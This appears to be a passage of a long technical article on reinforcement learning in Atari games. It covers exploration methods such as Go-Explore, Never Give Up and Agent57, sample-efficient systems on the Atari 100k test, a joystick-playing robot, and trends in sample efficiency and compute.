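An agent that ignored the points still found more than half of the rooms, and in the best setting four out of five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point. The best agent that also learned from points often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. According to Burda and colleagues, this was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal state. Researchers kept using it for years. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), for example,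 uses it in its Montezuma's Revenge experiments.

### Go-Explore

A curious agent still has to return to the edge of what it has explored before it can go further, and a mistake on the way ends the attempt. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2019) separated returning from exploring. Its program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, picks a promising one, restores the emulator to that point and explores from there. It adds any new situations to the archive as starting points for later searches.

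In the example with five steps and a one in ten chance at each, the program needs about ten tries per step, or 50 in total, instead of 100,000. Once it has reached the pole, it never has to find the first ladder again.

This search produces a sequence of actions that works only if the game repeats exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes a second phase, in which the program adds randomness to the game and trains an agent to imitate the best solution. So Go-Explore also learns from demonstrations, but it produces them itself.

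Go-Explore scored over 43,000 in Montezuma's Revenge without being given any knowledge of the game. Ecoffet and colleagues call this almost four times the previous best, but their comparison leaves out the higher score from the human demonstration. When they gave Go-Explore knowledge of the game, its mean score rose to over 650,000. With such knowledge, it was also the first learning program to score above zero in Pitfall.

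The main objection to the method was that it restored saved positions, which the human tester could not do. The 2021 version could also return to a saved position by playing its way there.

### Never Give Up

A novelty reward that fades over the whole of training can fade too early. The agent has to cross the first room in every attempt to reach new ones, but crossing it earns no reward once the room has become familiar. If the reward fades before the agent can cross the room reliably, exploration stalls.

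*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) added a form of novelty that resets with every attempt. Its agent, built on R2D2, stores a description of each situation it meets during the current attempt and earns a reward when its current situation is far from the nearest ones in this memory. In a new attempt, the agent can earn this reward in the first room again, but it soon stops earning it if it stays there.

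The description has to leave out irrelevant changes, or an agent standing on a busy street would earn novelty rewards for every passing car. The developers therefore trained a network to guess from two consecutive screens which action the agent took between them. Such a network learns to represent what the agent can control.

The agent combines this short-term novelty with random network distillation:

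novelty reward = short-term novelty × lifelong multiplier, kept between 1 and 5

If the short-term novelty is 0.2 and the multiplier is 3, the reward is 0.6. In a place the agent knows well from earlier attempts, the multiplier falls to 1 and the reward falls to 0.2, but the reward never disappears. The agent also learns 32 policies, or ways of playing, in a single network. One is rewarded only for points, and the rest add the novelty reward with different weights.

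In the later comparison by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, Never Give Up averaged 19,094 in Montezuma's Revenge and 15,334 in Pitfall, well above the human scores. It used no demonstrations, emulator resets or knowledge of either game. The Pitfall result was unreliable, however, because the scores varied by about ±15,107 across training runs.

The remedies differ a lot in what they require:

| Method | Year | Score in Montezuma's Revenge | Extra information |
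|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | 2016 | 3,439 | none |
| Ape-X DQfD | 2018 | 29,384 | human play |
| Learning from YouTube | 2018 | 41,098 | videos of human play |
| Single demonstration | 2018 | 74,500 | human play and emulator resets |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | above the human average | none |
| Go-Explore | 2019 | over 43,000 | emulator resets |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 2019 | over 650,000 | emulator resets and facts about the game |
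| Never Give Up | 2020 | 19,094 | none |

These scores are only roughly comparable, because the groups trained for different lengths of time and added different amounts of randomness to the game.

Never Give Up still failed in Skiing and Solaris, and it scored lower than R2D2 in games that R2D2 had already learned. In Surround, where two players try to trap each other, R2D2 got the best possible score of 10, while Never Give Up scored −9.3, close to random play. Never Give Up's median score over the 57 games was 1,344%, lower than R2D2's.

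### How Agent57 chooses between ways of playing

Never Give Up trains each of its 32 policies the same amount, whether or not that policy is useful in the game. Agent57, which DeepMind presented in March 2020, adds a controller that chooses among them.

Each policy has a weight for the novelty reward, from 0 to 0.3, and a discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, which determines how far into the future rewards count. The policy with no novelty reward has the longest horizon because points can be far apart, while those with the largest novelty weights have short horizons because novelty rewards are frequent.

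The controller picks one policy at the start of each attempt, and the agent follows it until the attempt ends. The controller then records the game score, without the novelty reward. Half of the time it picks a policy at random. Otherwise it picks the one with the best average over the last 160 attempts, with a small bonus for policies it has rarely tried. It ignores older results because a policy that was useless early in training may become the best one later. Each of the 256 copies of the game has its own controller, and a separate controller picks the policy used in testing.

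Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues observed that the controller's choices varied by game. In Skiing, it soon settled on a long horizon. In H.E.R.O., it generally chose exploratory policies with short horizons throughout training. In Beam Rider and James Bond, it started with exploratory, short-horizon policies and later moved to ones with longer horizons and more weight on points.

Agent57 also estimates future points and future novelty with separate networks, because the two can call for opposite behavior. The developers showed this in a small test world where picking up a coin earns a reward and ends the attempt. The agent earns points fastest by going straight to the coin, but it finds more novelty by avoiding the coin and wandering around. When novelty rewards were large, a single network had trouble learning both behaviors. Separate networks raised Never Give Up's score in Surround from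 −9.3 to 9.8.

The last change was to train the agent's memory on stretches of 160 decisions (about 11 seconds of play) instead of 80 (about five seconds). In Solaris, this alone raised the score of one version of R2D2 from 6,566 to 52,501.

The developers tested the controller separately by adding it to a version of R2D2 without curiosity. The table shows human-normalised scores derived from their results.

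| Game | Never Give Up | R2D2 with controller | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 402% | 63% | 197% |
| Pitfall | 233% | 3% | 284% |
| Private Eye | 144% | 58% | 115% |
| Solaris | 54% | 596% | 387% |
| Skiing | −56% | 104% | 101% |
| Surround | 4% | 121% | 118% |

R2D2 with the controller beat the human baseline in 54 games. It missed Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, which Never Give Up had all passed. Curiosity helped with rare rewards and a flexible horizon helped with late ones, which supports the distinction between the two. Agent57 needed both methods to pass all 57 games, but it scored half as much as Never Give Up in Montezuma's Revenge.

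### The lowest margins

Agent57 passed the human baseline in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The remaining six took much longer, and Skiing came last, after 78 billion. Relative to the human baseline, Agent57's lowest final scores were 101% in Skiing, 110% in Freeway, 115% in Private Eye and 117% in Pong.

Some of these margins are small because the best possible score is not far above the human score. The maximum score in Pong is 21, or 118%. The best possible result in Skiing is −3,272, or 108%, so Agent57 could not have beaten the human score there by much.

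Even so, the Skiing result is weak evidence of superhuman play. Agent57 averaged −4,203 against the human −4,337, a lead of 134 points, but the spread across its six training runs was ±608. The developers also reported the highest average reached at any point in training, which favors the agent when scores fluctuate. They wrote that a version of R2D2 with a fixed discount factor of 0.9999 surpassed the human baseline in Skiing, but their table lists its score as −4,596, slightly below the baseline. In Private Eye, Agent57's lead was about 10,000 points and the spread was nearly 30,000.

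### Full coverage without a record median

Agent57's median score was 1,933%, slightly below R2D2's and well below MuZero's 2,382%. Raising an agent's scores in its five worst games from 0% to 150% does not change a median near 2,000%, because those games stay in the lower half.

Puigdomènech and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary agents and 20 tasks. One scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight, for a mean of 240% and a median of 200%. The other scores 150% on every task. The first agent has the higher mean and median, although it can't do eight of the tasks at all.

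MuZero resembles the first agent. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, where Agent57 scored about 1,800%, but did no better than random play in Venture. To show such failures, the Agent57 paper also reports a mean that counts every score above 100% as 100%. Agent57 got 100% on this measure, Never Give Up 95%, R2D2 94% and MuZero 90%.

Coverage also lowered scores in the easier games. R2D2 with the controller, which did not use curiosity, had a median score of 2,358%, well above Agent57's. Once an agent has explored a game thoroughly, further play by its curious policies is mostly wasted.

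Like DQN, Agent57 has to be retrained for each new game, as MIT Technology Review pointed out. It also learned slowly, even in Asterix, which is easy to explore. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored 2,778 in Asterix, about a third of the human score, after 1 billion frames, or about six months of play. MEME, the paper's successor to Agent57, scored 861,781 after 200 million frames.

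## How little play does a system need to reach human scores?

Agent57 played Skiing for 78 billion frames, or about 41 years at normal speed, before it passed the human baseline. The DeepMind tester who set that baseline had practiced each game for about two hours. Since 2019, many researchers have given learning systems the same two hours of play to see how well they do.

### How fast people learn

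In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited novices online and asked each to play one of four unfamiliar games for at least 15 minutes. They told the players only that the arrow keys and the space bar worked. Even after its full training, Double DQN scores lower than people in two of the games, Frostbite and Venture, but higher in the other two, Amidar and Stargunner.

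The novices did better than random play within the first minute. They reached the level of DeepMind's tester within 15 minutes in three of the games and were approaching it in Amidar. In all four, they needed only a few minutes to pass the scores that Double DQN had reached after 115 hours of play.

The comparison with the tester makes the novices look somewhat better than they were, because Tsividis and colleagues plotted each person's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports how two of its authors did in Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo while hopping between ice floes. The tester averaged 4,335 points. One author scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. The other scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 after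 no more than 20. One milestone in a 2016 survey of AI researchers also has a 20-minute limit.

A larger study used 90 games that are simpler than real Atari games but similar in style. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, recorded 300 people playing them and measured learning with one number:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

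In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps has an efficiency of 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005, and the median person was slightly faster. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and never completed a third. Even counting only those steps, its efficiency is 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower than that of the 1,000-step player.

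Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow did no better on average. People generally finished a game within 1,000 actions, when both systems are still choosing actions at random.

### What people already know

A person who sees a key and a door on the screen can guess the goal before touching the controls. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a small game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, then redrew it to hide different clues. The layout and the shortest route to the goal stayed the same, and 120 new players tried each version.

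| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain colored blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look attractive, useful ones look dangerous | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
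| Objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues are hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original version, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did when both were plain blocks. Players lost even more time when they could not tell which parts of the screen were objects. With all the visual clues hidden, they moved almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

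The 2017 study by Tsividis and colleagues included a similar experiment with a milder change. They blurred Frostbite's birds, fish, crabs and clams so players could see that something was there but not what it was. Players averaged 417 in their first game, compared with 356 for the normal version, which is not a significant difference. A bird in a game could be food or an enemy, so recognizing it doesn't help much. Information about the rules helped a lot more. Players who first read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848, and those who watched a good player for a minute and a half averaged 1,144. Without such help, people needed about five minutes of play to score around 1,000.

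So part of the human advantage comes from knowledge acquired before the game starts. Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a curiosity-driven learning system in an even simpler game. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, while the system needed about 4 million, or roughly 1,300 times as many. When the game was redrawn without familiar objects, people needed 6,500 and the system still needed about 4 million, which reduced the ratio to about 600. However, the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from prior knowledge and how much from people's ability to learn.

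In their 2021 study, Tsividis and colleagues tried the reverse and built some of this knowledge into a program, EMPA. It starts with general ideas about objects, movement and goals, and works out a game's rules from what happens when things touch. If its character has never touched a kind of object, EMPA plans a way to touch one. It was more efficient than people in about two thirds of the 90 games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs in 79. But its designers gave it a list of the objects and their positions instead of pixels, and it only considers rules that can be written in the language used to program the games. A system with that much help would not count as general in the Atari tests.

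### The Atari 100k test

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the two-hour test and a learning system called SimPLe. SimPLe could make 6,400 decisions in each of 16 rounds of play, for a total of 102,400, or 114 minutes. Later researchers rounded the limit to 100,000 decisions.

The test used 26 games, chosen because either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play in them within the limit. This choice makes sense, because a game in which every method scores zero can't show which method is better. But it also means that the results of SimPLe, the first system tested, helped determine which games were included.

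The 26-game test leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory, though Private Eye, one of the last games on which Agent57 passed the human score, is an exception. A median above 100% on this test is therefore a weaker result than the same median over all 57 games.

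The two-hour limit applies only to play in the real game. The emulator pauses while the system computes, so a system can use days of computation to learn from its two hours of play. The most successful methods all make heavy use of this extra computation.

### Practicing in a learned simulator

SimPLe uses its two hours of play to build a simulator of the game, called a world model, and does nearly all of its practice there. The world model is a neural network that takes the last four screens and an action, and predicts the next screen and the reward. SimPLe begins with a round of random play and trains the world model on the recording. It then practices in the world model, makes another 6,400 decisions in the real game, and uses the new recording to improve the model. It repeats this 15 times. By the end, it has made 15.2 million decisions in the world model, equivalent to nearly 12 days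 of play, compared with two hours in the real game.

The simulator's errors accumulate, because each predicted screen becomes part of the input for the next prediction. After a few hundred steps, the simulated game may differ greatly from the real one. Kaiser and colleagues therefore start each practice run from a real situation in the recording and stop it after 50 decisions, or about three seconds. They use an estimate of future rewards in place of the rest of the game.

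Small objects are another difficulty. Most of a Pong screen is background, so a model can predict nearly every pixel correctly and still leave out the ball. To prevent this, training ignores any pixel whose color the model already predicts with more than 97% confidence, so the model learns only from the rest.

SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow in almost all of the games, and in Freeway it was more than ten times as efficient. Its scores were still far below human level. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, list its mean score as 44% and its median as 14%. In their table, it beats the human baseline in only two games, Crazy Climber and Krull. Results also varied a lot between training runs. Kaiser and colleagues found that the best of SimPLe's five runs beat the human score in six games.

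With 20,000 decisions, or about 22 minutes of play, the results were poor. With 50,000, they were almost as good as with 100,000. By 500,000, PPO, a standard method that learns without a model, had caught up.

SimPLe's early lead may not have come from its simulator. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for a million decisions, and other researchers soon showed that it did much better when tuned for short training. In a comparison over the 26 games, the retuned version and SimPLe each won 13. One such version had a median of 20%, higher than SimPLe's, but a mean of only 26%.

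The Dreamer systems, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also practice in a learned simulator, but it uses compressed internal states, so they don't have to draw every imagined screen. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists scores for one of them, DreamerV3, after 100,000 decisions. In the nine games from Alien to Chopper Command, DreamerV3 far exceeds the human baseline in Boxing, at 683%, but falls below it in the other eight. Its median over the nine is 29%. It comes close to the baseline in Assault, at 89%, but reaches only 10% in Asterix and 5% in Amidar.

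### Planning with little data

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues presented in 2021, was the first system to beat the human mean and median on the 26 games. It is a version of MuZero, which searches through imagined sequences of actions before each move. MuZero itself did badly when Ye and colleagues gave it only 100,000 decisions, with a median of 23%.

One reason is that MuZero's model gets very little feedback. It learns from rewards and from its own estimates, and most moves in an Atari game bring no reward. EfficientZero adds another source of feedback. The model predicts the next hidden state from the current one and an action. When the real next screen arrives, the system converts it into a hidden state too, and training brings the prediction closer to it. Each hidden state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so the model gets feedback even from moves that bring no reward.

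EfficientZero also changes how rewards are predicted. If the paddle in Pong is far from the ball, it is clear that the player is about to lose a point, but hard to tell on exactly which frame. MuZero predicts the reward at each step, so a prediction that is one step early counts as two errors. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps, which is easier and is the quantity the search uses.

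The third change is in how the system learns from old recordings. A system with two hours of data has to reuse what it recorded early on, when it played badly. If it learns from the long-term results of those games, it will underestimate good positions that it went on to play badly. EfficientZero takes only a few steps of reward from an old recording and estimates the later rewards by running a new search from that point with its current skill.

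Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn. The median fell from 109% to 34% without the extra feedback on hidden states, to 55% without the prediction of total rewards, and to 84% without the correction for old recordings.

The table gives results after 100,000 decisions, all from the comparison by Ye and colleagues. The counts in the last column come from their scores for individual games.

| Method | Main idea | Mean | Median | Games above human, out of 26 |
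|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | practice in a simulator | 44% | 14% | 2 |
| Rainbow, tuned for little play | settings for short training | 26% | 20% | 1 |
| MuZero | planning in a learned model | 56% | 23% | 5 |
| SPR | Q-learning that also predicts future states | 70% | 42% | 7 |
| EfficientZero | MuZero with the three changes | 194% | 109% | 14 |

DQN has a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games, but with about 500 times as much play.

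EfficientZero's average owes a lot to Breakout, where it scored 1,432%. Without that game, the mean drops to 145%. The median is more robust, though the two games in the middle, Q\*bert at 102% and Pong at 116%, are both close to the human baseline. (The text of the article also gives a median of 116% in one place, but the individual scores work out to 109%.)

EfficientZero scored far below human level in most of the other 12 games. It reached 8% in Alien, 2% in Seaquest and 0.1% in Private Eye. In Frostbite it averaged 296 points after two hours of play, about what the online novices scored in their first game. The two researchers who tried Frostbite beat the tester's average within 20 minutes. So although EfficientZero's median is above human level, it falls far short of a person's ability to learn any of these games quickly.

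Whether EfficientZero or DreamerV3 looks better also depends on how the scores are summarized. DreamerV3 scores higher in five of the nine games from Alien to Chopper Command, but EfficientZero passes the human baseline in four of the nine and DreamerV3 in only one.

### Larger networks and more reuse

A system can also get more out of two hours of data without search or a simulator. BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", is a descendant of DQN that Schwarzer and colleagues presented in 2023. It uses a much larger network and trains on the same recordings many more times, and it does not plan ahead.

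According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, BBF works best with eight network updates per decision. That is 32 times as many as DQN makes. If both use batches of the same size, BBF uses each recorded transition about 256 times on average, compared with eight for DQN.

Heavy reuse normally hurts learning because a large network can memorize a small set of recordings, and what it learned from its poor early play can interfere later. BBF therefore resets part of its network at intervals. The recordings remain in memory, so the network can relearn quickly from better experience than it had the first time. BBF also shrinks the network's weights slightly during training, which discourages memorization, and changes how far ahead it looks as training goes on. It takes from SPR the extra task of predicting its own future internal states, which has much the same purpose as the extra feedback in EfficientZero.

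Feigenbaum and colleagues reran BBF on the 26 games. Because of limited computing power, they used two updates per decision, so their results probably understate what BBF can do. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the human-normalised scores from all games and training runs, was 84%. Like the median, this measure is not skewed by a few huge scores, but it uses more of the data.

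They then tested whether a larger system would do better still:

| System | Size of the networks | Interquartile mean | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million weights | 84% | 1 |
| BBF with one wider network | 210 million weights | 72% | 14 times as much |
| Five BBF networks that average their estimates | 195 million weights | 96% | 8 times as much |

The single wide network did worse than the original, probably because it memorized its recordings. In the five-network version, each network makes different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. That version beat ordinary BBF in 15 of the 26 games. The gain is fairly modest for eight times the computing time, and with five training runs per game, its size is somewhat uncertain.

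The five-network system scores 96% on this measure, just short of human level. The same calculation on EfficientZero's average scores gives roughly 104%, although that figure leaves out the variation between its runs. BBF's relatives are therefore competitive with a planning system without using search themselves, but five years after EfficientZero, they had not clearly overtaken it at this training intensity.

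### Where the records stand

EfficientZero V2, a planning system that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, appears to hold the record on the 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names it as the best system on the test, ahead of the paper's own new world model. Feigenbaum and colleagues later claimed to improve on BBF, but they did not claim to beat the planning systems.

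Researchers still use the test in 2026, often to compare variations on earlier designs. *From Observations to Events* (2026), for example, adds event recognition to two existing world models and compares one of the resulting systems with DreamerV3. Newer systems do not always score higher. NASDAQ, a form of Q-learning, also beats the human baseline only in Boxing among the nine games from Alien to Chopper Command, and its median over those games is 14%, half of DreamerV3's.

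The best-documented result on all 57 games needs far more than the two hours of play allowed in Atari 100k. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that MEME, which succeeded Agent57 two years later, in 2022, passed the human baseline in every game with about 200 times less play than Agent57. MEME still needed about 400 million frames per game, or 77 days at normal speed, which is about a thousand times the Atari 100k limit.

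The results for two hours of play and for all 57 games are hard to combine. EfficientZero beat the human baseline in 14 games, all from a selection that leaves out the hardest ones. A median above 100% over the full set requires beating the baseline in about half of the 57 games, so EfficientZero would need roughly 15 more wins among the 31 omitted games. To beat the baseline in every game, it would also have to find the treasures in Pitfall and learn to play Skiing within two hours.

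A small prediction market covered this combination. Manifold's *When will SOTA for Atari 100k pass human median and mean score* let traders bet on when the best available method would do this "on all 57 games" with 100,000 samples. It had to be one learning algorithm, but it could train separately on each game and use different settings for each. The odds were:

| When it happens | Probability |
|---|---|
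| Before 2023 | 13% |
| During 2023 | 37% |
| During 2024 | 15% |
| During 2025 | 2% |
| During 2026 | 2% |
| 2027 to 2031 | 2% |
| 2032 or later, or never | 2% |

These add up to 73%, and most of the rest was on an unlabeled answer. The market seems to have had only five traders, so the odds reflect a few people's opinions.

The question could also mean either that the mean and median over the 57 games must both exceed 100%, or that the method must beat human scores in each game. Manifold shows no winning answer. If the method must beat human scores in each game, the traders, who had put 67% on dates before 2026, were almost certainly too optimistic, because the best two-hour systems with published scores for each game fail to do so in many of the easier 26. Treated as a single forecast, that 67% has a squared error of 0.67² = 0.45 if the event did not happen, compared with 0.25 for a forecast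 of 50%. If only the mean and median count, a method could qualify while failing completely in Montezuma's Revenge, and the traders may have been more accurate.

### A robot at the joystick

In all of these tests, the emulator makes the game easier than it is for a person. It pauses until the system chooses an action, provides a perfect copy of the screen and carries out every action immediately. Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, built a robot that plays without these advantages.

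In *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), a camera films a small screen, a desktop computer chooses an action, and three motors move an unmodified Atari joystick and press its button. The game runs at 60 frames a second whether or not the computer is ready. The games run in the ALE, on a small computer behind the screen, rather than on a real console. The system also gets some help that a person would not need. Markers on the display show the camera where the corners of the game are and whether the last reward was 1, 0 or −1.

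A system that plays by moving a joystick takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to an image, not counting the time its neural network needs to choose an action. This delay is similar to a person's reaction time. The game advances by about ten frames in that time, so the system is always acting on an outdated image. It also learns from only one copy of the game, whereas Agent57 collected experience from 256 copies at once.

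The robot's first motors wore out their plastic gears, and then its jerky movements wore out the joystick. Javed and colleagues switched to metal gears, made the movements smoother and added a reflex that briefly cuts power to any motor that pushes too hard.

The robot then learned six games (Assault, Asterix, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Seaquest) for five and a half hours each, nearly three times the Atari 100k limit. Javed and colleagues repeated each experiment at least four times, for about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The system improved in all six games, but the researchers report average reward per step instead of human-normalised scores, so the results can't be compared directly with EfficientZero's. In Pong, the system lost more points than it won over the five and a half hours, so it was not a strong player for most of that time.

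Javed and colleagues also moved the trained systems to a second robot with the same design. Performance dropped in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it, because slight differences between the two robots upset the timing. In the two games where they let the system keep learning on the second robot, its play improved again.

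## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods?

In 2015, DQN needed 200 million frames of play per game to reach its published scores. By 2021, EfficientZero had a slightly higher median score on 26 games after 400,000 frames. Over the same years, other systems raised their scores by playing much longer than DQN and using far more hardware. A forecaster who tracks only the best score each year can't distinguish these two trends, which may continue at different rates. In 2021, Dorner, a researcher at ETH Zurich, tried to separate them by measuring how quickly sample efficiency had improved.

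### How Dorner measured sample efficiency

Dorner fixed a target score and asked how much play each method needed to reach it:

sample efficiency = 1 / frames needed to reach the target score

Dorner compared how many frames of play each method needed to reach a target score, so a method that needs 20 million frames is twice as efficient as one that needs 40 million. This is easier to interpret than comparing scores after a fixed amount of play, because it is unclear whether a doubled score means doubled skill. The targets were the median scores of four earlier systems over the 57 games: DQN, Double DQN, the dueling network and C51.

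The study used only published training curves, which plot a method's median score against the number of frames it has played. Dorner noted where each curve first reached the target. To find papers, Dorner started with known ones and checked the 30 most relevant Google Scholar results that cited the main Atari papers, repeating the search for recent years only. Dorner then followed references from paper to paper until no new results turned up. Thirteen methods had usable curves for all 57 games.

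Dorner treats each paper as a measurement of the best method available on its publication date, even if the paper's own method was worse. If one paper reaches DQN's score in 20 million frames and another, six months later, needs 30 million, Dorner records 20 million on both dates, so the fitted trend reflects six months without progress. A trend fitted only to new records would leave out the second paper, and one unusually good result would influence it more.

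Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target. Dorner also tried two other ways of fitting the trend, which give these doubling times in months:

| Target score | Every paper counts | New records only | Continuous record up to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Dueling network | 15.4 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 42.6 |

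The first two rows are fairly stable, but the last is unstable because the record for reaching C51's score changed only once in three years. This makes the 18-month figure at the slow end of Dorner's range much less certain than the 11-month figure for DQN's score.

Published training curves could distort the trend because they rarely reach the scores that the same papers report in their tables, and DQN's falls short by more than almost any other. DQN may therefore look slower than it was, which would exaggerate later progress. Researchers also had little reason in the early years to reduce the amount of play their methods needed, because the emulator produced frames easily and other researchers judged them by final scores. Some of the later improvement may have come simply from researchers starting to pay attention to how much play their methods used.

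Progress was also uneven. C51 was only slightly more efficient than the dueling network, which had appeared more than a year and a half earlier. Several improvements soon followed, but the record set in 2018 still stood in 2020. Dorner still thinks the trend was probably faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years. The trend was similar to that in image recognition, where the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months.

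### How much of the progress came from more play

Between 2015 and 2020, the largest amount of play any project used per game grew from 200 million to 90 billion frames. It grew 450-fold, doubling about every seven months, which was faster than sample efficiency grew.

Dorner converts 200 million frames to 38.6 hours of play, but the correct figure is 38.6 days. The mistake does not affect the doubling times, which are based on frames. But comparing 38.6 hours with the 47.6 years of play in 90 billion frames would wrongly suggest that play had grown more than 10,000-fold.

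Fan says Agent57 practiced for longer than the Atari games had existed, so no human record holder could have had as much practice. He wants researchers to compete for the best scores within 200 million frames.

Dorner found that the best median score doubled every 12 months with unlimited play, but every 23 months when play was limited to 200 million frames. Scores under the limit therefore grew at 12/23, or 52%, of the unrestricted rate, and Dorner infers that roughly half of the progress came from more play.

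Dorner attributes the other half to a combination of algorithms and computation, since a system can use larger networks or train on each frame more often. The networks in the DQN family stayed the same size, so better methods probably explain much of their improvement. But the retuned versions of Rainbow clearly used more computation to reduce the amount of play they needed. In short training runs, they reached the original's score with less than a tenth as much play, mainly because they updated their networks more often. One version used 32 times as much computation per frame, so if it needed exactly a tenth of the frames, it used about three times as much computation overall.

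The split also assumes that the effects of more play and better methods are independent. Dorner doubts that DQN would have improved much with billions of frames, judging by its training curve. Ape-X and R2D2 could use that much play because they collected and learned from experience differently. If a new method makes extra play useful, there is no obvious way to divide the gain between them.

The calculation also treats each doubling of the score as equal progress, an assumption Dorner avoided when defining sample efficiency. The two trends rest on few data points, and comparing only the first and last systems gives a different split. The median score rose by a factor of 9.3 from DQN's 79% to MuZero's 731%, both with 200 million frames. A version of MuZero trained on 20 billion frames reached 2,382%, a further factor of 3.3. On a logarithmic scale, about 65% of the total rise came at a fixed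 amount of play and 35% from the extra play. "Roughly half" is a reasonable summary of Dorner's trends, but the share from extra play could easily be a third.

### What the trend implied for later years

DQN's result with 200 million frames dates from February 2015. If the play needed for the same median halves every 11 months, the number of frames needed t months later is:

frames = 200 million / 2^(t/11)

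Getting down to 400,000 frames, the two hours allowed in Atari 100k, takes a 500-fold improvement. That is 8.97 doublings, or 99 months, which leads to the spring of 2023. The 20-minute limit in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, 72,000 frames, takes a 2,778-fold improvement. That is 11.44 doublings, or 126 months, which leads to the summer of 2025. The dates depend heavily on the doubling time:

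| Doubling time | DQN's median within 400,000 frames | DQN's median within 72,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2022 | 2024 |
| 11 months | 2023 | 2025 |
| 15 months | 2026 | 2029 |
| 18 months | 2028 | 2032 |

Only the 11-month figure comes from the trend for DQN's score. The others come from higher targets and give a sense of the result's uncertainty. Dorner's range leads to a difference of eight years by the second date, even though it looks narrow.

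In 2021, EfficientZero passed DQN's median on the 26 games using 400,000 frames, more than a year ahead of Dorner's 11-month doubling trend. On its own, that result implies a doubling time of about nine months. But the 26 games leave out most of the hardest ones, and Dorner's trend covers all 57, so the result does not show that the full trend had accelerated.

MEME, published two years after Agent57, passed the human baseline in all 57 games with roughly 200 times fewer frames, and this is a stricter target than DQN's median. The reduction equals 7.6 doublings in efficiency, each taking three to four months. But this compares only two systems, and the first system to do something is often very inefficient. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames mainly because of a few games, so improvements in those games could greatly reduce the total. Dorner's figures for DQN's median are weak evidence about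 such games.

None of these trends can continue indefinitely. At 11 months per doubling, by about 2040 a system would need only a single frame to reach DQN's median. Dorner gives a similar example from a simulated walking task, where a system would learn from one sample within six and a half years if the trend continued. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when the trend will slow, as well as how fast it has been.

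### Years of play in a few hours

Wall-clock training time fell while the amount of play grew. Dorner lists how long four systems trained on each game, and the last column gives the resulting speed.

| System | Year | Frames | Training time | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days | 240 |
| Ape-X | 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 53,000 |
| R2D2 | 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 87,000 |
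| MuZero | 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours | 463,000 |

MuZero processed 100 times as many frames as DQN in about a nineteenth of the time. It used tens of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while Ape-X and R2D2 used hundreds of processor cores and one graphics chip. The training times are a poor measure of total computation because each system ran on different hardware.

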